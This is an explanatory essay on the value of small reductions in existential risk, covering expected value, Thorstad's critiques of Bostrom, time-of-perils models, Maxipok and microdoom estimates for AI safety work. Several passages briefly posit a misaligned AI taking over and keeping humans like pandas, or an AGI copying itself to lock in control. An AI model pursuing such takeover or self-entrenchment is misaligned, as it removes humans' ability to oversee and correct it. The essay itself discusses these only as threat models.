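# Motivation to reduce existential risk when actions only lower its probability

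## What lowering the probability of catastrophe means

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are commonly cited as possible causes. Nobody knows how to rule out such a catastrophe, so a treaty, a laboratory safety rule or a year of somebody's work can at most make one somewhat less likely. People who accept this still disagree about whether lowering the probability is reason enough to act, and about whether that kind of reason motivates anyone.

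The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the definition in *Existential Risks*, which requires the damage to be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. "Extinction" alone would not be an adequate definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern must be premature extinction. She also describes futures in which people survive but things are about as bad. A war might reduce the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation might never return, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the world permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds the example of a misaligned AI that takes over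 and conserves humans roughly as humans conserve giant pandas.

Greaves concludes that "potential", sensibly understood, amounts to the *expected value* of the future, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Her example is a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, humanity would have lost almost none of it, since that future remains possible. That can't be right, because the expected value of the future has collapsed.

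Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100 units and a future with one is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the expected value is 80. Under the dictatorship, the expected value is about 1. An action that lowers the probability from 20% to 19.9% raises the expected value from 80 to 80.1. Whether that is a large gain depends on how much value the 100 units represent, and some philosophers argue that the amount is astronomical.

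The sum simplifies by sorting all futures into two groups and assuming that the action changes only the probability of each group. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which this simplification leads to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make every surviving future 5% worse. In the units above, the lower risk is a gain of 1 and the poorer futures are a loss of 5, so the world is worse off by 4 even though extinction has become less likely. Lowering the risk is therefore enough to justify an action only if the action doesn't change the value of the surviving futures, as the running example assumes.

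### Absolute and relative reductions

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. Many writers also use the phrase for the threats themselves, as in "pandemics are an existential risk". If existential risk over the coming century is 20%, lowering it to 19.9% is an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points and a relative reduction of 0.5%, because 0.1 is 0.5% of 20.

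*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) distinguishes relative from absolute risk reduction. A relative reduction by a fraction *f* takes a risk *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, while an absolute reduction by *f* takes it to *r* − *f*. "A 10% reduction" of a 20% risk could therefore mean a fall to 18% or to 10%. The gap between the two widens as the starting risk shrinks. A programme that removes 0.5% of whatever risk there is lowers a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points, but a 2% risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Expected value depends on the absolute reduction, so anyone who knows only the relative reduction also needs an estimate of the century's initial risk.

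The period over which the risk is measured matters just as much. If the risk per century is constant at *r*, the risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 20% a century, that comes to about 89% over ten centuries. If an action lowers the risk in this century to 19.9% and leaves the other nine unchanged, the ten-century risk falls by only about 0.013 percentage points, because most of the futures in which the action prevents a catastrophe this century have one in a later century. If the later centuries are safe, the same action lowers the ten-century risk by nearly the whole 0.1 points.

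### A thousand futures

The difference between a 20% and a 19.9% chance of catastrophe is hard to picture, so it helps to imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Without the action, 200 of them end in catastrophe, and with it, 199 do.

The device goes back to Laplace, who defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates a problem with this definition. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is one half if all side lengths are equally likely, one quarter if all face areas are, and one eighth if all volumes are. If even cubes can be divided into equal cases in several ways, there is little hope of finding a single natural way to divide a century of history. Somebody has to estimate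 the 20% first, from evidence or judgement, and then divide the futures so that each has a thousandth of the probability. The picture makes the estimate easier to understand but is not evidence for it.

Suppose first that the action can help but never harm. Then, out of 1,000 futures, 800 survive whether or not anyone acts, 199 end in catastrophe either way, and the action turns catastrophe into survival in exactly one. The chance of making the difference, meaning the probability that one's own action determines the outcome, is therefore one in 1,000, which equals the absolute reduction. The action prevents one of the 200 catastrophes that would otherwise occur, so the relative reduction is 0.5%.

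Humanity survives in 801 of the futures, and in 800 of those it would have survived without the action. So even someone who acted and then saw the century end well should give odds of 800 to 1 that the action made no difference. People who dislike the thought of having had no impact will mind this a good deal, although it doesn't change the action's expected value.

### The effects that cancel out

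The claim that only one future changes assumes that the action never does harm, which is true of few real actions. A treaty that slows a dangerous technology might allow time for safeguards in some futures and let a more reckless government take the lead in others. If it averts catastrophe in 11 futures and causes catastrophe in 10 others, it changes the outcome in 21 futures, although the total number of catastrophes falls by only one.

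| Number of futures, out of 1,000 | Action never harms | Action helps and harms |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without the action | 800 | 790 |
| End in catastrophe with or without it | 199 | 189 |
| Catastrophe averted by the action | 1 | 11 |
| Catastrophe caused by the action | 0 | 10 |
| Total catastrophes if someone acts | 199 | 199 |

The bottom row shows a net effect of one catastrophe fewer in both columns, but in the right-hand column the action changes 21 futures, ten of them for the worse. A forecast of "20% without, 19.9% with" fits either column. The absolute reduction of one in 1,000 is therefore the minimum chance that the action makes a difference, and the true chance could be far higher if making things worse counts as a difference.

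For nearly any action, the number of futures in which it prevents or causes a catastrophe may be much higher than the net change. Greaves gives the example of helping somebody across the road. The delay alters who meets whom and so which people are later born, and a century later one of those people might bring about a permanent dictatorship. Not helping could have the same sort of result by another route, and nobody can predict which choice would. A trivial kindness may change a great many of the 1,000 futures while leaving the expected number of catastrophes the same. Since nearly any action may have large gross effects, they can't count in its favour on their own. If only the expected value of the future matters, only the net figure counts. But someone who wants to have been a rescuer, or who dreads having caused a disaster, has a reason to ask in how many futures the action would prevent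 a catastrophe and in how many it would cause one.

### What the shares are shares of

Most people don't think 1,000 futures exist side by side, so "19.9% of futures" must mean something else. There are three main interpretations.

The change from 20% to 19.9% may describe degrees of belief about a single future. Humanity will either get through the century without a catastrophe or it won't, and 19.9% is how confident someone is, or should be given the evidence, that it won't. On this reading, the action has a small chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the course of events is already fixed, the action will either prevent the catastrophe or make no difference to whether it happens, and the one-in-1,000 chance reflects our ignorance of which.

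A person's estimate of a risk can fall without the danger changing. Good news about a virus might lower a reader's estimate from 20% to 19.9% without saving anyone. Greaves considers the reverse case, in which people living under a dictatorship discover that it has secretly been permanent all along. The discovery makes their outlook far bleaker, but the catastrophe happened earlier, at the takeover. She therefore asks how things would go *if* an event occurred, given what it causes, rather than what one should believe on learning that it occurred. Lowering the risk has to be understood in this causal sense, because otherwise people could lower it just by avoiding bad news.

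The shares may instead be physical chances, which are features of the world regardless of what anyone believes, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a given time. But if physics is deterministic at bottom, the future that actually happens had a probability of 1 from the start, so no action could lower the chance of catastrophe. Greaves replies that less fundamental theories have real chances of their own. A fair coin has a one-half chance of heads in any useful description of coins, and President Kennedy's estimate of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis, "between one out of three and even", could describe a chance in the same way. It is unclear which level of description is the right one, however, and Greaves finds this awkward enough that she leans towards evidence-based probabilities.

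If such chances do exist, an action can objectively reduce the danger even when it makes no visible difference. Taking one bullet out of a revolver makes a game of Russian roulette safer, even for a player who would have lived anyway. But the split into 800, 199 and one then becomes doubtful. If outcomes are fundamentally a matter of chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened had nobody acted, and so no particular future that the action rescued.

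On the last reading, all the futures exist. In many-worlds quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum process happens in its own branch of reality. Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act* explains that the theory gives each branch a weight. The share of futures has to be a share of that weight rather than of the number of branches, because *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* reports the philosopher David Wallace's view that there is no definite number of branches. A 20% belief also need not correspond to 20% of the branches. A person might be 20% confident that some technology is deadly, and if it is, it may be deadly in nearly every branch.

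### Whether it is worth doing, and whether anyone will do it

So far, the discussion has covered what a small reduction in probability is. Two questions remain, and people easily confuse them. The first is whether a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth making. The second is whether a person will still be willing to make it, knowing that it is only 0.1 points and that, even if no catastrophe happens, the odds are 800 to 1 against the reduction having mattered.

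Philosophers standardly distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). A person can recognise a normative reason without being moved by it, or do what it favours for other reasons. A donor might go through the arithmetic, find no fault in it, and feel nothing about one future in 1,000. A researcher might spend a decade on pandemic preparedness because the problems are absorbing and the colleagues are good company, without ever having done the sum. Moral judgements typically move people at least to some degree, as the encyclopedia's entry on moral motivation (2006) observes. They also fail to move people fairly often, and such a failure is no evidence that the judgement was false.

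So different evidence bears on each question. Value calculations can show that a reduction is worth its cost, given figures for the stakes and the size of the reduction. Estimates of what one person or programme achieves supply the second figure, and any error in them carries into the calculation. Neither can settle whether expected value should govern a choice when the probabilities get very small, which is a philosophical question. Experiments on giving can show how donors respond when success becomes less certain, though only at stakes an experimenter can arrange, and a finding that people give less to long shots would not show that long shots are a bad use of money. The accounts of people who work on existential risk are the most direct evidence about the motive itself, but they come from people who found some way to carry on. Those who did the same arithmetic and chose to do something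 else have had less reason to write about it.

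## The expected-value argument for small reductions in risk

The value of reducing the risk from 20% to 19.9% depends on how much the future would contain if humanity survived. Bostrom made a deliberately cautious estimate in 2013, which Thorstad (2023) quotes and criticizes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom assumed that humanity never leaves Earth, never creates software minds, and continues with one billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The expected gain from lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, an absolute reduction of 10^−8, is then 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

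David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several papers against the argument, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, saving a hundred million lives would cost $500 billion. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would therefore be worth spending up to $500 billion on an action that will almost certainly change nothing. The fall in risk from 20% to 19.9% would be worth 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

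Thorstad argues that the expected-value calculation uses the wrong numbers. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that extra happy lives make the world better in proportion to their number and that we should choose by expected value. He also sets aside risk aversion and any doubts about acting on tiny probabilities.

### Ten million centuries in a row

Bostrom's calculation works only if the 10^−8 is a cut in the risk over the whole billion years, which Thorstad calls the cumulative risk. At a constant risk *r* per century, humanity survives all ten million centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. An action that adds 10^−8 to this chance must leave it at 10^−8 or higher. Solving (1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10^−8 gives *r* ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000, so the action must leave the risk no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad's own figure is 1.6 in a million, which corresponds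 to a survival chance nearer 10^−7. The difference doesn't matter here, because many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone, around a hundred thousand times higher than either figure.

Thorstad concludes that the reduction in risk Bostrom calls tiny is actually enormous, and that nobody alive today could achieve most of it. People today may be able to lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they can hardly lower it a million centuries from now.

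That is right if the risk is about the same in every century. But 1.8 in a million is an average, which can be tiny even if the present is very dangerous. Humanity could go through 82 centuries at 20% risk each and still have a 10^−8 chance of lasting the billion years, provided the risk then fell to zero. Dan Keys made a similar point in a comment on the blog version posted by Eevee and Thorstad. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion. Raising the 1% to 1.01% then adds Bostrom's 10^−8 to the chance of lasting the billion years, without changing the risk in later centuries. Thorstad replied that anyone who expects the risk to decline has to justify it, since the usual story is that rapidly advancing technology drives the risk.

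### The constant-risk model

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) calculates the expected value of the future if the risk doesn't decline, using a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk is *r* in every century, and there is nothing of value after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which sums to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole future is therefore worth four centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

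Now suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. When the risk is higher, the action removes more of it, but the expected future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

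Under these assumptions, Bostrom's hundred million lives fall to 50. His scenario has 10^9 lives per century, and an absolute reduction of 10^−8 from a starting risk of 20% is a relative reduction of 5 × 10^−8, which amounts to 50 of those lives. At GiveWell's price, saving 50 lives costs $250,000, whereas saving a hundred million costs $500 billion. The fall from 20% to 19.9% would still be worth five million lives, and a programme that achieved it for less than $25 billion would still be better value than bed nets. But the case would then depend on the programme's cost and effectiveness, because the size of the future could no longer make up for a high cost or a small effect.

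The model also implies, oddly, that a given absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. The value of the reduction is proportional to 1/*r*, so the same 0.1 percentage points are worth a hundred times more if the risk is 0.2% per century than if it is 20%. On this model, people who argue that humanity is in terrible danger to persuade others to reduce it make the reduction look less valuable.

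Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might restore an astronomical value. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing 10% of a 20% risk this century is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows quadratically, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times the present century. Quadratic growth gives a huge figure, five million times the present century, if the risk is already as low as 0.02% per century, but this doesn't help anyone who thinks the risk is 20%. Without growth, removing 10% of a 20% risk in every century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

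### Other dangers, and fewer people

The constant-risk model lumps all dangers together, but somebody who works on just one of them also faces the problem that the others remain. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical $250 billion programme that removed 1% of the risk of biological catastrophe, assuming a future of ten billion people for a million years. One of their three estimates of the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, rather than in every century, the cost rises again to between $35,000 and $100,000.

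Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. Even if the total risk is only 1% per century, the one-century programme costs far more, at $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life. The programme is therefore not far better than every alternative, but it could still be a sensible purchase for a state, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

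Thorstad's remaining objection is that the future population may be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. Bostrom's figure of a billion people at a time is below today's eight billion, but fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, even with no catastrophe. Multiplying 30 billion by a 10^−8 reduction in risk gives 300 expected lives saved, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

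Some people reply that groups with high fertility will make up a growing share of the population, or that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling fast in those groups too, that children inherit their parents' attitudes to family size only imperfectly, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far.

Thorstad also considers a future in which humanity spreads through space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared two ways to spend a million dollars: a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life today, or a slightly better chance of surviving the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, the second option has the higher expected value if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony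 needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out ships. The second option is then better only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century, and at Tarsney's original threshold the spending on health has 500 times its expected value.

The low population figures are uncertain, however. Thirty billion is a projection that assumes present trends continue, and Thorstad accepts that it could be wrong. Even a modest chance of a much larger population would account for most of the expected value. Thorstad notes that digital minds, if anyone creates them and programs them to value expansion, might come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

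### If the danger is temporary

The picture changes completely if the risk is high now but will soon be low. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that a civilisation enters when it acquires the power to destroy itself, and leaves, if it is lucky and prudent, once it has learned to limit that power. Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and that the risk afterwards drops for good from *r* to a much lower level *s*. The safe period is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s* to a civilisation that reaches it. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, and humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). The action is therefore worth

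*fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

plus a small amount, never more than *fv*, for the additional dangerous centuries that people live through.

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, includes the following values, in multiples of *v*, for an action that removes 10% of a 20% risk this century.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
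|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad writes that the value is 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table both give 16. If the later risk is instead one in a million, the value is about 16,000 centuries. Bostrom's original calculation is the extreme case, with one dangerous century followed by ten million perfectly safe ones.

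The length of the dangerous period matters so much because humanity has to survive all of it. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterward, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

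Thorstad thinks there is little reason to expect a time of perils that is both short and followed by near-perfect safety. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad points out that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Merging countries into a single actor would therefore multiply the number of people each one cares about by at most twenty, while the risk has to fall by several orders of magnitude. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk approaches zero. But consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas most pessimists fear technologies, and the result depends on societies allocating their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the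 next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

This list omits the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but leaves it aside as too difficult for a single paper. This is a considerable gap, because some of his critics rely on the idea.

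### How much confidence is enough

His critics mostly don't claim that a safe future is likely. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes only a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would avoid all the others until it got there. These doubts divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100. Supposing only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the available space divides it by another 100. Some estimates put the number of future people around 10^30. Giving such an estimate a 1% chance of being right, and dividing by both factors of 100, leaves 10^24 expected lives, so lowering the risk by one in a billion would save 10^15 lives in expectation. He also argues that a civilisation doomed to last only 10,000 years could be immensely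 valuable if it used the time to create huge numbers of happy digital minds.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that if there is even a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high, they are already high in expectation. He considers it a mistake to calculate only from the model that seems most likely to be true. Thorstad (2025) quotes and disputes this passage in *The nontrivial probability gambit*. Thorstad's 2022 abstract reads rather like an example of this mistake, since it moves from the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" to doubts about the importance of reducing existential risk.

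Chappell is right about the logic, as the figures above show. Suppose there are only two possibilities. If the danger never ends, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v*. If it ends after two centuries and the risk falls to one in a million, the same action is worth about 16,000*v*. The second possibility contributes more to the expected value than the first if its probability is above roughly six in a million.

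Thorstad replies that the probability could be even lower. For the hypothesis to be true, the risk must be startlingly high today, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or 10^−5, or even 10^−15. For comparison, he imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^−100. There are countless stories about the far future, and most are incompatible with each other, so most must have minute probabilities. Thorstad thinks anyone who gives one of them a higher probability should argue for it.

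He also objects to how often his critics argue that a small chance is enough. They say it about future safety, then about population, then about whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are tiny. Each time, they give up some orders of magnitude, and even the most optimistic estimates can absorb only a limited number of such reductions.

Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. He added that people can reasonably start from different views of what is plausible, and that Thorstad can't put the whole burden of proof on the other side. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out an important difference between the two hypotheses. People don't want to die in disasters, and that probably won't change, so many of them will try to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is trying to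 bring about the carols.

Given that pressure, anyone who puts the probability of lasting safety below six in a million would need to argue for it, and Thorstad hasn't. But people's desire to survive is better evidence that the risk will fall than that it will fall to one in a million and stay there. If it fell only to 1%, the action in the example would be worth 1.6*v*, and a small chance of that adds very little. The argument has also changed, as a commenter called mhendric told Bentham's Bulldog. It began with the number of people who could live in the future, but it now also depends on some chance that humanity will remove nearly all other dangers, perhaps with a technology that is itself dangerous. People who find that far-fetched will see less reason to act.

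### Which futures take the catastrophe's place

In the earlier picture of 1,000 futures, the action turned one catastrophe into survival. Bostrom assumes in his sum that this rescued future is average among all those in which humanity survives, but it may not be.

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that lowering the risk of extinction may shift probability to worlds that are barely better than extinction. In the constant-risk model, for example, with a 20% risk per century, a rescued future lasts five centuries on average, counting this one, and has a one-in-five chance of ending in the next century. If instead only this century and the next are dangerous, four out of five rescued futures reach safety. There is also reason to expect a rescued future to be worse than average. If one alert inspector prevents a laboratory accident that would have killed everyone,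 the world still has careless laboratories.

The economist Philip Trammell develops a similar idea in *Which World Gets Saved*. He argues that the value of averting a particular catastrophe depends on how good the future would be given that the catastrophe was only just averted, and this can differ from one catastrophe to another. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful species or a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. Preventing a world war disproportionately saves violent worlds, because a world war is more likely to destroy a violent species.

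Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that humans can become permanently peaceful, with a future worth 100, and a 30% chance that they will always be prone to war and mass torture, with a future worth −100. Deflecting the asteroid then saves a future with an expected value of 40. If a war that kills everyone is nine times as likely in the violent case, a world saved by preventing that war has about a 79% chance of being violent, and its expected value is about −59. Trammell compares the risk of war in a case like this to a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn".

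Commenters reasonably objected that wars can start by accident, and that a near miss of that kind isn't evidence of a violent species. They also argued that human behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so one leader's willingness to start a nuclear war is weak evidence of how people will behave in a thousand years. Trammell accepted that much of the work against nuclear war also prevents accidents, which might leave little difference between that work and deflecting asteroids. He also agreed that a full analysis might vindicate the simple aim of reducing existential risk. Another commenter had often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

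So far, Trammell's point is a reason to doubt that all reductions of 0.1 points are equally good, but hardly a reason to oppose any particular one. To oppose one, we would need to know how much more likely the catastrophe is in bad worlds than in good ones, and the factor of nine above is made up.

### Making the surviving futures better

Bostrom condensed his view into a rule of thumb that he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it, and the world government that prevents extinction but makes every surviving future 5% worse is their counterexample. They split the gain from an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *b*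 for doing nothing useful and *x* for the action. The gain is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving futures better. In the running example, lowering the risk from 20% to 19.9% adds 0.1 units through the first part. The surviving futures have an 80% chance of happening, so an action would have to improve them by 0.125%, from 100 units to 100.125, to add the same amount through the second part alone. This holds whether those futures contain 10^10 lives or 10^52, so the size of the future can't by itself favour reducing existential risk over improving the surviving futures.

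Maxipok would still be a good rule if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and nearly as good as possible, and nobody could do anything to create one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three defences of it:

- Any society decent enough to survive might gradually converge on the best way to live. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.
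- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving societies might get close to it. But there is no obvious limit to how bad a future can be. If terrible futures can be far worse than good ones are good, even a very small chance of them could make survival bad in expectation, which is no help to Maxipok.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future without it would count for almost nothing. They are agnostic about this, but note that different groups may divide up the resources of space. A third of them might go to the best use and the rest to something else, and the result would be neither worthless nor nearly perfect.

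A defender of Maxipok can also argue that only an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference, because the effects of wars, revolutions and constitutions eventually fade. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that some arrangements could become permanent within this century. An artificial general intelligence assigned to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check them for changes. Groups that settled other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely, so the first to arrive would permanently set the values there. MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in is at least as likely in the coming century as extinction. Their recommendations include delaying irreversible decisions, putting renewal clauses in major treaties, and preventing any single country or company from controlling advanced AI.

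This estimate rests on arguments about technology that nobody has built, so it deserves the same scrutiny that Thorstad gives to claims of lasting safety. If civilisation will probably end within a few centuries anyway, preventing extinction now and improving institutions are both less valuable, because their benefits would probably last only that long. Doubts about whether institutions can last reduce only the value of improving them, since extinction is permanent without anyone having to enforce it.

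## Estimates of how much one person or programme lowers the risk

The running example assumes that an action lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9%. Someone choosing a career or setting a budget has to estimate the reduction, and one person will achieve far less than 0.1 percentage points. A convenient unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in existential risk. The fall from 20% to 19.9% is 1,000 microdooms.

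If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering the risk by one microdoom saves about 8,300 of the 8.3 billion people now alive, in expectation. Saving that many with bed nets, at GiveWell's $5,000 per life, would cost about $41.5 million. This conversion leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on how long humanity would last. It overstates the lives saved if people would survive the catastrophe, as they might under a permanent dictatorship. The 8,300 is an average, because the reduction has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one.

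### One more person in AI safety

A simple model from 2023 estimates how many microdooms one more person contributes by working in AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It starts with 350 people in the field and takes 100,000 as the ideal number. A workforce of that size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. Returns diminish logarithmically, so the reduction that *n* people achieve is

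*R*(*n*) = 0.2 × ln(1 + *n*) ÷ ln(1 + 100,000).

The 351st person adds *R*(351) − *R*(350) = 0.0000494. This matches the model's result of 49 microdooms and is equivalent to saving the lives of about 410,000 people alive today, in expectation.

The field has since grown to about 1,100 full-time workers, according to a September 2025 count, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. At that size, the formula gives 16 microdooms for one more person. If the original 350 covered only technical researchers, the comparable number is 600 and the formula gives 29. The count leaves out people who do safety work at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. If including them brought the total to 2,000, the figure for one more person would be about 9.

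Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the original estimate from 49 microdooms to 35. The estimate is much more sensitive to the 20 points, which are a guess, because it is proportional to them.

The shape of the curve is also a guess, and its early part is hard to believe. Under this formula, the first person to work on AI safety lowered existential risk by 1.2 percentage points, and the first 350 lowered it by 10.2, more than half of what 100,000 people could achieve. A straight line avoids this problem. If growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points, each extra person lowers it by about 10 microdooms.

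### Why the next person adds less than the average

The 350 people on the logarithmic curve average 291 microdooms each, but one more person adds only 49. Someone deciding whether to join should use the lower figure, since the average includes what others would achieve anyway. A 2022 career estimate used an average, giving the field a 10% chance of averting an AI disaster and dividing that by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000. On the logarithmic curve, 500 people would achieve 90% as much as 1,000.

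One reason is that each safety measure reduces the risk that other measures can remove. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but the second one adopted lowers it by only another 0.25.

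Returns don't have to diminish everywhere, however. If a problem needs a whole laboratory, the first few researchers may achieve almost nothing and the person who completes the team a great deal. Nobody has enough evidence to say how returns actually change as more people join.

An average also hides the differences between people. Another version of the 2023 model supposes that the 350 workers have already lowered the risk by 10 points, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the impact, following a Pareto distribution. The average is then 286 microdooms, but the person in the middle contributes only 31. Somebody at the 10th percentile contributes 14, and even somebody at the 90th contributes 269, which is still below average. (An exact Pareto curve with these settings puts the 90th percentile lower still, at about 118.)

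A newcomer who has no idea how their impact will compare with other people's can reasonably use the average in an expected-value calculation, after adjusting for the difference between average and marginal impact. But the average is a poor prediction of how their career will go, because more than nine in ten people will have less impact than that. They should revise the estimate as they learn about their prospects from their early research and job offers.

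### A calculator with more cautious assumptions

Anyone who puts existential risk from AI below 20% has to reject the 20-percentage-point reduction. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) instead uses a relative reduction, assuming that each doubling of the field's research removes 5% of whatever risk exists. Hazem built this calculator as a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, while choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship.

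The stated inputs give the following chain:

1. The student graduates in 2029 and has 3.6 years to work before artificial general intelligence arrives. Junior researchers produce less than average, so this counts as 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the field.
2. Adding 1.7 to 15,000 is a tiny fraction of a doubling, and removes about 8.4 millionths of the risk.
3. The initial risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, so the absolute reduction is 0.063 microdooms.
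4. Somebody else might have done the same work, so only 30% of it counts. That leaves 0.019 microdooms.

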